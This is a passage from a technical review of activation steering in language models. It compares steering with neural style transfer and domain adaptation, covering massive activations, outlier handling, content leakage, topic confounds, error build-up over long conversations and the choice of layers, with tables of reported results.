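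The paper mentions that multiplying all activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked, which doesn't fit the explanation. The peaks stay just as large relative to the other activations, but the style loss shrinks by the fourth power of the constant and the content loss only by the square. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the overall size of the activations, not from flattening the peaks. The experiments that removed and restored the residual connections don't depend on the explanation about peaks.

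### Massive activations in language models

Transformers also have residual connections, and their activations include far larger extremes than those described so far. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest activation in a middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. A short sentence produced roughly 40,000 activations in that layer, and at most four were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13-billion-parameter version they appeared only at the first token, while in Mixtral they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of".

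In the smaller Llama 2, these values appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, whereas in ResNet they build up gradually. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), one or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them along, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the start of this process to a single channel in the input of one MLP layer. A token develops massive activations if its value in that channel is extreme enough.

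Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs these values by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
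| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Massive activations therefore work like constants that the model relies on but that carry almost no information about the text.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a broader test in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Holding the three most extreme channels at zero or at their median throughout the network raised the loss in every model. Most tokens have no massive activation, so the median is an ordinary value, which probably explains why using it did harm when using the average in the earlier experiment did not. The test used only eight sequences.

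Language models also have outlier channels, whose activations are unusually large at most tokens rather than just a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten in the smaller Llama 2, none of which had massive activations. But in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B is an outlier channel that also has massive activations.

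### The link between droplets and language models

Most current language models use RMS normalization before each layer, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square. The pixel normalization that removed StyleGAN's droplets uses the same formula. Through this division, an extreme value shrinks the other channels of its own token but can't affect other tokens. In the smaller Llama 2, the two massive activations at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the root mean square of the 4,096 channels about 46. Dividing by 46 turns an ordinary activation of 0.2 into 0.004. The next layer then receives almost the same vector for that token, whatever the text.

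Qiu and colleagues cite the StyleGAN work and argue that outliers in language models work like the spikes, letting the model control the scale of the other activations. They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models from scratch with different design changes.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Normalization replaced by a function of each activation alone | 73 | 2.216 |
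| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 | training failed | – |
| Gates in the attention layers | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gates in the attention layers and after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

A gate is a learned multiplier that depends on the input. It lets the model adjust the scale directly, much as weight demodulation gave StyleGAN's generator another way to handle scale. Adding gates shrank the outliers and slightly lowered the loss, whereas clipping the outliers without a substitute did harm. In a larger model, Qiu and colleagues also found that most of the learned weights applied after normalization were close to 1, but the outlier channel's weight was as low as 0.004. So the channel contributes little itself and mainly shrinks the others.

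This is direct evidence from language models for the kind of explanation that Karras and colleagues proposed for images, though other explanations remain possible. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) builds on the idea that a large value protects a token during training because it makes normalization weaken the gradients that pass back through the token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that rearranging the normalization suppresses massive activations without making the model worse, so they are not inevitable. But anyone steering an existing model has to work with the outliers it already has.

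### Outliers when fitting the vector

*One Vector or Many?* provides the clearest measurement in steering. At layer 20 of Granite-3.1-2B, an IBM model, the vector at the first token has a median length of 4,146, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. The first token would therefore dominate a difference of means fitted on individual tokens. The paper excludes the first token of every text and any other token whose vector is more than ten times the median length. On Granite, the second rule removed only the openings of eight comments that consisted of one repeated character, and on Gemma-2-2B it removed nothing.

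If the first token's vector is much the same in every text, it cancels when we subtract one mean from the other, provided it has equal weight in both sets. Suppose we average over all tokens, and the texts are 50 tokens long in one set and 100 in the other. The first token then contributes a vector of norm 83 to the first mean and 41 to the second. The difference of means therefore contains a component that reflects only the length of the texts, and its norm is 41, almost three times that of an ordinary token's vector.

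That calculation shows how the vector could go wrong, but it doesn't measure the effect on the generated text. The single-layer experiments in *One Vector or Many?* all use vectors fitted without the extreme tokens. Contrastive activation addition should be less affected by this problem because it records activations at the answer letter, which is neither the first token nor a full stop.

Whole examples can also be outliers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computed 500 difference vectors for each of 20 concepts, from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. An ordinary average gives longer vectors more influence. If 95 vectors of length 1 point east and 5 of length 10 point north, the average points 28 degrees north of east. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging reduces the angle to 3 degrees.

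In Gemma 3 27B, this scaling improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point on a 100-point scale that combines the strength of the concept with the quality of the text. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. The more the vectors' lengths varied within a concept, the more the scaling tended to help (correlation 0.65). This did not hold in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less, so Robertson and colleagues recommend the scaling by default only for Gemma 3 27B. They did not trace the long vectors to massive activations.

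Another common practice is centring, which means subtracting the mean activation over a whole dataset. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes it as a way to reduce the influence of general biases in the model when no matched counterexamples exist. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, the overall mean is $p\,\bar h^{+}+(1-p)\,\bar h^{-}$, and centring gives

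$$\bar h^{+}-\left(p\,\bar h^{+}+(1-p)\,\bar h^{-}\right)=(1-p)\left(\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\right)$$

This vector has the same direction as the ordinary difference of means but is shorter. Centring therefore removes a constant shared by both groups, which would otherwise dominate the mean of the positive examples. But it handles a constant with unequal weight in the two groups no better than difference-of-means steering does.

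### Outliers when applying the vector

A steering vector has little effect on a token with massive activations. On Granite, a steering vector as long as an ordinary token's activation vector would be only 0.35% as long as the first token's, and normalization shrinks both by the same factor.

Extreme tokens can also make steering look weaker than it is when researchers report its strength relative to the average length of the unsteered vectors, as Raj does. For a 20-token prompt on Granite, that average is about 221 with the first token and 14.4 without it. A steering vector of length 14.4 would therefore have a ratio of about 0.07 if the average includes the first token and 1 if it doesn't.

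Some methods control the length of the steered vector. *Selective Steering* (2026) scales the difference of means to length 1 and preserves the length of the activation vector during steering. If the length isn't preserved, adding a vector of equal length at right angles to the activation makes the result 41% longer. RMS normalization removes this extra length from the next layer's input. But later layers add their usual amounts to the residual stream, and these change the direction of a longer vector less. Preserving the length keeps their relative influence the same. This argument follows from the formula for RMS normalization and doesn't by itself show that the text improves.

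Maps that rescale activations carry a further risk because they move values farthest from the source mean the most. With a source mean near zero and a slope of 0.9, a massive activation of 2,557 would move by about 256, even if the two contrast sets had the same mean. The experiments on Llama 2 show that setting such a value to zero is disastrous, but they don't show how much a 10% change would matter.

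The range limit in AcT, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, would prevent this distortion. In a 100-token text with one massive activation of 2,557, the average that AcT uses for fitting is only about 26. The massive activation would therefore lie far outside the fitted range, and the map would not change it. AcT's maps mostly act on the outputs of attention and normalization layers and not on the residual stream, so this exact case may never arise.

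They did test the limit in general, on toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, using nine ranges from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. The range from the lowest to the highest source value removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by less than one point. Having no limit raised perplexity further. The limit matters most when the source values are less spread out than the target values, because the slope is then above 1 and the map pushes outlying values even further out.

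Rodríguez and colleagues also tried fitting AcT on the highest or lowest value of each activation in a text instead of its average. The model's MMLU score fell from 51.9% with averages to 47.0% with the highest values and 45.9% with the lowest. Using the highest values also removed less toxicity than using averages.

The range limit is also sensitive to extremes, because the lowest and highest source values set it. In the example of 99 ordinary values and one of 100, the range would extend to 100, although nearly all the ordinary values would typically lie between −3 and 3. Cutting off the top and bottom 1% of source values would make the range depend less on a single text. Rodríguez and colleagues included that version among their nine, but the full range gave the better trade-off on their data.

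## How is content lost, or copied in from the examples?

Content leakage takes two forms. In content leak, the output loses some of the input's content, and in reference leakage, it picks up subject matter from the examples. Both forms occur in style transfer and in steering.

### Restyling a picture twenty times

A single round of style transfer usually leaves the photograph recognisable, so small losses are hard to see. An, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *ArtFlow*, made them visible by repeating the transfer 20 times with the same painting, using each result as the next photograph. They tested AdaIN, whitening and coloring, and Avatar-Net, which replaces patches of the photograph's activations with similar patches from the painting. After 20 rounds, all three methods had lost nearly all the detail of the original photograph.

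Part of the damage is reconstruction error. All three methods encode the picture with VGG-19, whose pooling layers discard some spatial information, so the decoder can't restore the picture exactly. Each round of encoding and decoding adds a little more error.

Training also biases AdaIN's decoder, which learns to sacrifice some accuracy in the content to match the painting's style. When An and colleagues trained it on the content loss alone, that loss settled at a clearly lower value. They also ran pictures through AdaIN's encoder and decoder 50 times without any style transfer, and odd artistic patterns gradually appeared.

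Avatar-Net also loses content in the transfer step. When it replaces a patch of the photograph with a patch from the painting, the new activations contain no information about the original patch.

An and colleagues prove that AdaIN and whitening and coloring are free of this last problem, under a particular definition. They assume that activations $f$ split into a content factor $C(f)$ and a style factor $S(f)$, which the transfer step recombines. The step is "unbiased" if its output $f_{cs}$ has the photograph's content factor and the painting's style factor:

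$$C(f_{cs})=C(f_c),\qquad S(f_{cs})=S(f_s)$$

For AdaIN, the style factor is each channel's mean and standard deviation, and the content factor is what remains after normalising. AdaIN's output has the painting's mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, so normalising the output gives back the photograph's normalised activations:

$$\frac{f_{cs}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}=\frac{f_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

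Applying AdaIN a second time with the same painting therefore changes nothing. If the first round turned 1, 3, 5 and 7 into 4, 8, 12 and 16, the mean and standard deviation already match the painting's, so the second round leaves the values unchanged. With a perfect encoder and decoder, twenty rounds would give the same picture as one.

The theorem is only as useful as its definition of content. Suppose a channel has the value 1 wherever there is sky and 0 elsewhere, and sky covers 60% of the photograph but 10% of the painting. AdaIN changes the sky positions from 1 to 0.34 and the others from 0 to −0.27. The spatial pattern is the same, so the step counts as unbiased under that definition, but a decoder may well draw a fainter sky. The channel's mean measured how much sky the photograph contains, which is content, but AdaIN treated it as style. Domain adaptation has the same problem when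 the two domains contain different proportions of each class.

To remove the other two causes, An and colleagues replace the encoder and decoder with one reversible network. Its main building block splits the channels into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$ and computes

$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=x_b+g(x_a)$$

where $g$ can be any network whose output has the right size. Going back only requires subtracting the same quantity, $x_b=y_b-g(y_a)$, so $g$ itself need not be reversible. The remaining blocks mix the channels with an invertible matrix or rescale and shift them. The network runs forwards to encode and backwards to decode, and the round trip loses nothing. With this network, AdaIN and whitening and coloring kept both factors intact when An and colleagues re-encoded the results, and the pictures were about as good as those of earlier methods.

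Steering has no separate decoder to repair, but the sky example also applies to language models, because their mean activations can contain subject matter too.

### Objects from the style image

Most recent work on reference leakage concerns diffusion models, step-by-step image generators such as Stable Diffusion XL. The user describes the subject in words and supplies an image for the style. *CLeaR* (Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a "leakage-degradation dilemma" in which methods that transfer style strongly also copy objects and layout from the style image, but suppressing those objects weakens the style.

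The amount of leakage measured depends heavily on the test. If the style image shows a dog and the prompt asks for a dog, nobody can tell whether the dog in the output leaked from the style image. *SafeStyle* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired 24 style images with ten prompts about unrelated subjects. It counted a generated picture as showing leakage if CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rated the picture closer to the style image's subject than to the prompt's. It measured style by the picture's similarity to the style image in another network, DINO.

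| Method | Pictures that leaked | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 100% | 0.518 |
| InstantStyle | 36.4% | 0.361 |
| StyleAligned | 25.8% | 0.399 |
| CSGO | 1.2% | 0.357 |
| StyleShot | 0.8% | 0.356 |
| SafeStyle | 0.8% | 0.474 |
| DEADiff | 0.4% | 0.384 |
| CleanStyle | 0% | 0.349 |
| StyleStudio | 0% | 0.305 |
| StyleID | 0% | 0.276 |

IP-Adapter, which feeds an embedding of the whole style image to the generator, has the highest style score because it copies the image. Copying therefore raises the style score, which should be independent of it. The leakage measure is also coarse. It counts a picture as leakage only if the wrong subject scores higher than the right one, so it can miss a teapot with a hint of the reference car in its outline.

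*Less is More* (2025) tries to correct the style score for copying by subtracting a leakage score. The leakage score measures how closely the output matches a description of the style image's content, relative to how closely the style image matches it.

Most of the remedies remove something from the style image's features. Zhou and Chen write a caption for the style image, generate a second image from the caption, and use that image's features $f_c$ as the content direction. They subtract $f_c$ from the style image's features $f$, then remove any remaining component along $f_c$. The subtraction is redundant, so the method just deletes one direction from the features. If $P$ is the projection that removes the direction $f_c$, then $Pf_c=0$ and therefore $P(f-f_c)=Pf$.

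Deleting content can also remove style. When Yang and colleagues removed the whole set of content directions, leakage fell from 27.9% to 0.8%, but style similarity also fell, from 0.485 to 0.445. Brushstrokes and shapes help to identify objects, so the content and style directions overlap. SafeStyle leaves the overlap in place, which raised style similarity to 0.530 but left leakage at 16.7%. Two further steps brought leakage back down to 0.8%, with a style similarity of 0.474. One sets how coarse or fine the transferred patterns are. The other caps the length of the edit at a fraction of the length of the activation it changes, much like a limit on relative steering strength.

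*Only-Style* (2025) adjusts the strength instead. During generation, it checks whether any patches of the new image contain more information about the style image's subject than about the requested one, and looks for the highest strength that prevents this. A single fixed strength failed on many images, either copying in the style image's subject or missing the style.

Averaging over several style images can reduce the amount of content copied from them. *Leveraging Diffusion Models for Stylization using Multiple Style Images* (Ruta, Djelouah and colleagues, 2025) averages the embeddings of images that share a style but show different things, which keeps the shared style and partly cancels the varying content. Steering by difference of means relies on the same effect. In both cases, averaging also keeps any content that the examples share, such as the sea in a set of seascapes.

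### The trade-off between style and content

StyleID never leaked in the test above, but it had the weakest style. It takes the attention keys and values from the style image and mixes the photograph's queries with those of the image being generated. The weight on the photograph's queries, $\gamma$, is normally 0.75 throughout, and a higher value keeps more content.

Kulkarni (2026), in *Scheduled Style Injection*, made 800 pictures per setting from 20 photographs and 40 paintings, and plotted the loss of content against the mismatch in style. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, the results trace a curve along which a closer style match loses more content. Lowering $\gamma$ gradually from 0.75 to 0.375 during generation, and adding a depth map of the photograph as guidance, gave better combinations of content and style than those on the curve. ArtFID, a score that combines both errors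 (lower is better), fell from 28.801 at a fixed 0.75 to 27.036.

That comparison alone is weak evidence, because the schedule behind the lower score has an average $\gamma$ of about 0.5 and so allows more style than a fixed 0.75 does. The comparison with the whole curve is fairer, although the curve has only three points. Raising $\gamma$ over time did worse than lowering it in every test, which makes sense if the early steps determine the layout. The depth map reduced the content error from 0.575 to 0.564 and hardly changed the combined score.

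### When the contrast sets differ in topic

Steering vectors can pick up subject matter through simple arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of the toxic texts in a contrast set are about football, but only 20% of the non-toxic ones are. Let $b$ be the average activation for a non-toxic text on another subject, $t$ what toxicity adds, and $u$ what football adds. If these contributions simply add up, then

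$$\bar h^{+}=b+t+0.8u,\qquad \bar h^{-}=b+0.2u,\qquad v=t+0.6u$$

At strength 2, the vector adds $1.2u$, which is more than the difference between an ordinary text and one about football. Subtracting the vector to reduce toxicity pushes the model away from football, even if the user asked about a match. Collecting more texts with the same imbalance doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

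The error in $v$ depends on how long $u$ is relative to $t$. If $t$ and $u$ are at right angles and have the same length, $v$ points 31 degrees away from toxicity. If $u$ is three times as long as $t$, the angle is 61 degrees, and $v$ points more towards football than toxicity.

In an experiment of this kind, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sorted the training texts for ten concepts into five topic groups and compared two training sets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of texts from a single topic. Each steering vector was the mean for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering quality score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to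 0.583. The paper's own filter, which doesn't need topic labels, raised it to 0.543.

The confound can also be an answer label rather than a topic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradiction items, the model's correct answers were almost all "contradiction" and its mistakes almost all "entailment". A vector that contrasts successes with failures therefore captures a preference for "contradiction". Steering with it can look like better reasoning on those items when the model is just giving that answer more often. Using the main direction of variation instead of a difference of means didn't help, and accuracy on items whose correct answer was "entailment" dropped to 44.2%.

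### Writing like a particular author

Personal style is hard to separate from content because authors write about their own subjects. Konen and colleagues computed a style vector by subtracting the average activation for all other styles from the average for the target style. If the target were an author's style, the vector would also contain that author's favourite topics. Two studies from 2026 hold the content fixed instead.

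In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write the abstract of a scientific paper from an outline, in the style of a given author. They took the real abstracts of three earlier papers by that author and had the model write its own version of each from the outline. The steering vector is the mean activation over the real abstract minus the mean over the model's version, averaged over the three papers.

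A classifier measured style by comparing each generated abstract with examples from 203 authors and picking the most likely author. Another language model compared the generated abstract with the author's real abstract for the same paper and chose the better one.

| Abstracts | Attributed to the right author | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no author information | 31.0% | 97.9% |
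| Model, three examples in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% |
| Steered | 34.5% | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuned, three examples in the prompt | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | – |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the 31.0% in the first row comes almost entirely from the subject of the paper. Steering gained 3.5 points out of a possible 22.2, or about seven abstracts out of 203. But steered abstracts did keep to the subject, with 97.5% matching their paper, compared with 96.6% without steering. Fine-tuning captured most of the style, but its output often repeated itself.

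Holding the content fixed helped a little. On validation papers, this contrast scored 36.0% and Konen's 34.0%, a difference of about four abstracts.

Using the model's own abstract as the baseline is convenient but adds a new confound. The contrast is now between human and machine writing, so the vector is $s+g$, where $s$ is the author's own style and $g$ is the general difference between human and model writing. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no control to separate the two. Subtracting the average vector over many authors would remove $g$, along with any style the authors share.

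Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, tackle a different task, rewriting an existing text to match an example of someone's writing. They have a language model paraphrase the example so that one aspect is reversed, such as figurative language made literal, while the meaning stays the same. This gives a separate vector for each of four aspects (tone, perspective, structure and figurative language), which they then merge. They check style, meaning and copying separately. These are results for Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B:

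| Method | Style similarity to the example | Meaning kept | Word overlap with the example | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with the example | 0.770 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Konen's contrast | 0.651 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| One vector from style-neutral pairs | 0.660 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| Four aspects merged | 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The plain prompt scored highest on style because, like IP-Adapter, it copies. Its outputs were 14 times as long as the original posts and shared many words with the example. Steering copied almost nothing. The merged vector had a tiny advantage in style on this measure and a larger one on another (0.678 against 0.655), and it kept the meaning best. But on tweets with a Llama model, its style score was higher (0.729 against 0.685) while it kept much less of the meaning (0.551 against 0.704).

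Increasing the steering strength involves the same trade-off as in images. In Tran and colleagues' tests, style similarity peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and preservation of meaning fell sharply beyond that, so they search for a suitable strength for each text.

### Keeping the topic out of the vector

Matched pairs cancel the topic without anyone having to name it, as long as the two texts differ only in the intended respect. Tran and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4.1 score what had changed in their paraphrases. Vocabulary changed most in 98.5% of cases where they asked for a change of vocabulary, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of cases where they asked for a change of structure, because reorganising an argument also alters its tone and wording. They also found that the vectors for different aspects share a strong common component, part of which may come from the model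 that wrote the paraphrases and not from the author.

If the topic is known, balancing is simpler. In the football example, weighting the texts so that football makes up half of each set gives exactly $v=t$. The study of label confounds also suggests balancing, with equal numbers of successes and failures for each label.

Another option is to delete the topic direction from the finished vector:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

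This removes all of $0.6u$, but also any part of $t$ that lies along $u$. If the cosine between $t$ and $u$ is 0.5, what remains of $t$ is 13% shorter than the original. That loss may be acceptable for football and toxicity, but less so for style and content, which the image experiments found to overlap.

*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on text in one style, such as formal writing, then runs the same text through the model with and without those weights. The steering vector is the average difference in activations, after some filtering for noise and outliers. Because both runs use the same text, topic can't enter the vector through a mismatch between texts. It could still enter through the fine-tuning if all the formal texts were about law. To discourage this, the training pulls together the activations of texts that share a style and pushes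 apart those that don't.

In a test of steering Qwen2.5-7B towards more complex explanations, this method scored 8.42 out of 10 for difficulty and 8.59 for accuracy. Without the comparison between the two runs, the scores were 7.90 and 7.95. When steering towards simpler explanations, the comparison made little difference. Unlike ordinary steering, the method requires extra training.

### Does damage build up as the model writes?

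Repeatedly restyled pictures deteriorate because each round starts from the last round's output. A language model also works from its own output, so damage could build up through the layers, the attention cache (stored results for earlier tokens, which the model uses to process later ones), or the text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that steering compounds across layers and tokens. It proposes instead editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt.

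Some vectors do build up through the layers. Applying AdaIN twice with the same target is the same as applying it once, but adding a vector at each of 36 layers puts 36 vectors into the residual stream. In the study by Popp and colleagues, each vector was about a third as long as the activation it changed, and adding one at every layer cut correct attribution to 2.5%, from 36.0% with three layers. When a trained network predicted the vectors, with a suitable size for each layer, correct attribution was still 35.0% with all 36 layers.

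Steering more tokens also does more harm. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity at every token raised the perplexity of its answers from 23.0 to 48.6, while steering a fifth of the tokens raised it only to 27.2. Five times as many edits caused about six times the increase, which is close to proportional given the uncertainty of 7.4 in the 48.6 figure, so these results don't show that the harm compounds. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random share of tokens and found a similar rise in perplexity and repetition in Gemma 2-2B. It also found that the best strength tends to be higher when fewer tokens are steered, which removes some of the benefit of steering fewer.

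*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is the most direct test of whether steering edits affect later tokens through the attention cache. It made a small reasoning model double-check itself less by adding a vector, with the same norm as the activation, at paragraph breaks. It then ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. The probability of the token right after an edit typically changed by a factor of 793. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of those tokens the probability changed by no more than about 20%. The vector's effect on double-checking also stayed the same up to the fiftieth paragraph.

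This is good evidence against build-up in the cache when edits are sparse. It doesn't cover steering at every token, since only about 1% of tokens came right after an edit. It also doesn't cover damage through the text, because both runs used the same text.

Long conversations include that route, and the decline in them can be severe. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* follows steered conversations with Qwen3-8B over 20 turns. The figures are averages over the first three and last three turns.

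| Method | Fluent replies, start | Fluent replies, end | Fluent and on the concept, start | Fluent and on the concept, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 65% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
| AcT | 83% | 76% | 52% | 37% |
| Filtered difference of means | 98% | 83% | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 91% | 71% |
| Unsteered | 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Replies steered with the plain difference of means fell into repetitive loops. A third of them were already damaged on the first turn, so the conversation may have amplified an existing fault. Replies steered with the filtered vector, which was also added at every token, degraded far less. The unsteered model stayed fluent, so conversation length alone did not cause the decline.

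That control matters because some decline is normal. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how often a model reuses its earlier sentences and phrases, and notes that both rates tend to rise in any conversation as the history grows. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a model wrote a long story from its own earlier passages. The plot drifted under every method, but incoherent language increased most with constant steering.

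Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) applies trained steering at every token, and it scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately. By turn 10 its score was 0.75. When training included earlier turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. Much of the decline was therefore avoidable and came from training on single replies.

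## Which layers should be changed?

In a language model, the middle layers are a reasonable place to start, but the best layer varies with the behaviour, the model and even the prompt. Vision researchers better understand what each depth represents, and they choose layers according to what needs to change. In both fields, an edit at one layer alters the statistics at others, which makes it harder to edit several layers together.

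### Small patterns early, large patterns late

VGG-19, the network behind most of the style transfer methods, has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, and the grid of positions gets coarser from one block to the next. Gatys and colleagues took content from one fairly deep layer, conv4_2 (the second layer of the fourth block). They took style from the first layer of every block, with equal weight on each. The deeper the layer, the larger the patch of the picture that can affect a single activation:

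| Layer | Used for | Position among the 16 layers | Width of the patch, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | style | 1 | 3 |
| conv2_1 | style | 3 | 10 |
| conv3_1 | style | 5 | 24 |
| conv4_1 | style | 9 | 68 |
| conv4_2 | content | 10 | 84 |
| conv5_1 | style | 13 | 156 |

Gatys and colleagues tested what each layer retains by starting from noise and adjusting the image until its activations at that layer matched a photograph's. Matching a layer in the first three blocks reproduced the photograph almost perfectly. Matching conv4_1 or conv5_1 preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. An early layer would therefore be a poor content target, because matching it would fix nearly every pixel and leave little room for the painting's style.

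They ran the same test for style, matching the Gram matrix at conv1_1 alone, then at the first two style layers, and so on up to all five. The patterns grew larger and more complex with each added layer, and using all five usually produced the most attractive pictures. So style involves later layers as well as early ones, and one of the five style layers, conv5_1, is deeper than the content layer.

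Li and colleagues, who introduced whitening and coloring, saw the same progression when they edited one layer at a time. The lower layers transferred simple properties such as colour, and the higher layers transferred more complicated local structures. Their full method works from the deepest of the five layers to the shallowest, decoding a picture after each edit. When they reversed the order, the later steps lost the fine detail from the first ones.

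This is probably because the decoder for the deepest layer has to redraw the whole picture from a grid one sixteenth as fine in each direction, so it replaces the existing colours and strokes. The edit at the lowest layer does much less damage to the results of earlier edits. It applies one linear map at every position, to activations that each depend on only 3 by 3 pixels, so it can correct colours and contrast but can't rearrange a large pattern.

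### Late, early or everywhere in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation researchers seem to disagree about which layers to change. Long and colleagues match feature statistics in the last layers, AdaBN adjusts every normalization layer, and MixStyle changes only early layers.

Long and colleagues chose the last layers because these are the most specific to their training data. They also cite evidence that the last layers can push two domains further apart, because each domain forms a more compact group in those layers. They matched three layers instead of one because they thought correcting a single layer couldn't undo the bias in the others.

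The AdaBN experiments gave different results. Li and colleagues measured how much each channel's distribution differed between two domains, using the symmetric KL divergence between two Gaussians, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

| Domains | Layer | Before AdaBN | After AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and webcam | early | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Amazon and webcam | late | 0.061 | 0.013 |
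| Amazon and SLR camera | early | 0.231 | 0.027 |
| Amazon and SLR camera | late | 0.050 | 0.014 |

The early and late layers both differed between domains, and for the second pair the early layer differed more than four times as much as the late one. But a small shift in a late layer could still do more harm than a large shift in an early one, because the classifier works directly from the late layer's activations.

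Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, wanted a classifier that works on domains absent from its training data. During training, they give some images a blend of their own channel statistics and another image's:

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

$$\gamma=\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(\tilde x),\qquad \beta=\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\tilde x)$$

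Here $\tilde x$ contains the other image's activations at the same layer, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ this is exactly AdaIN. About four fifths of the draws of $\lambda$ fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so an image usually keeps nearly all of its own statistics or takes on nearly all of the other's. The image's label stays the same, and the network learns to recognise a dog whether its statistics come from a photo or a sketch.

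They inserted this step after different blocks of a four-block ResNet and tested the network on two tasks. The first was recognising objects in an unseen style, such as sketches. The second was finding the same person in pictures from unfamiliar cameras, scored by how high the correct pictures ranked.

| Blocks followed by MixStyle | Object accuracy | Person-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.5% | 19.3 |
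| 1 | 80.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6% | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8% | 22.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7% | 20.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3% | 11.1 |
| all four | 75.6% | 10.2 |

Including the last block was worse than not using MixStyle at all. Zhou and colleagues plotted the activations and found information about the domain in the first three blocks and about the label in the fourth. Mixing statistics after the fourth block therefore gives an image of a dog some of the features that identify a guitar, while its label remains "dog". In person matching, mixing after the third block already did some harm, perhaps because the colour and texture of people's clothes help to identify them.

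The methods suit different layers because they treat the statistics differently. MixStyle trains the network to ignore whatever it mixes, so it should be applied only to layers whose statistics carry little information about the answer. Long and colleagues make the two domains' features similar in the late layers, while the classification loss keeps those layers useful. AdaBN reverses the shift and rescaling of each channel in whichever layers they occur.

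The choice of layer also depends on how the domains differ. If a new camera changes the colours, or the images are drawings instead of photographs, much of the difference appears in early layers. If the objects themselves look different, or appear from new angles, more of the correction probably has to happen in late layers. The three groups used different networks, so their results can't be compared directly. In *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the MixStyle group also mixed the statistics of unlabelled target images with those of labelled images, and still did this in shallow layers.

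### Is the middle of a language model best?

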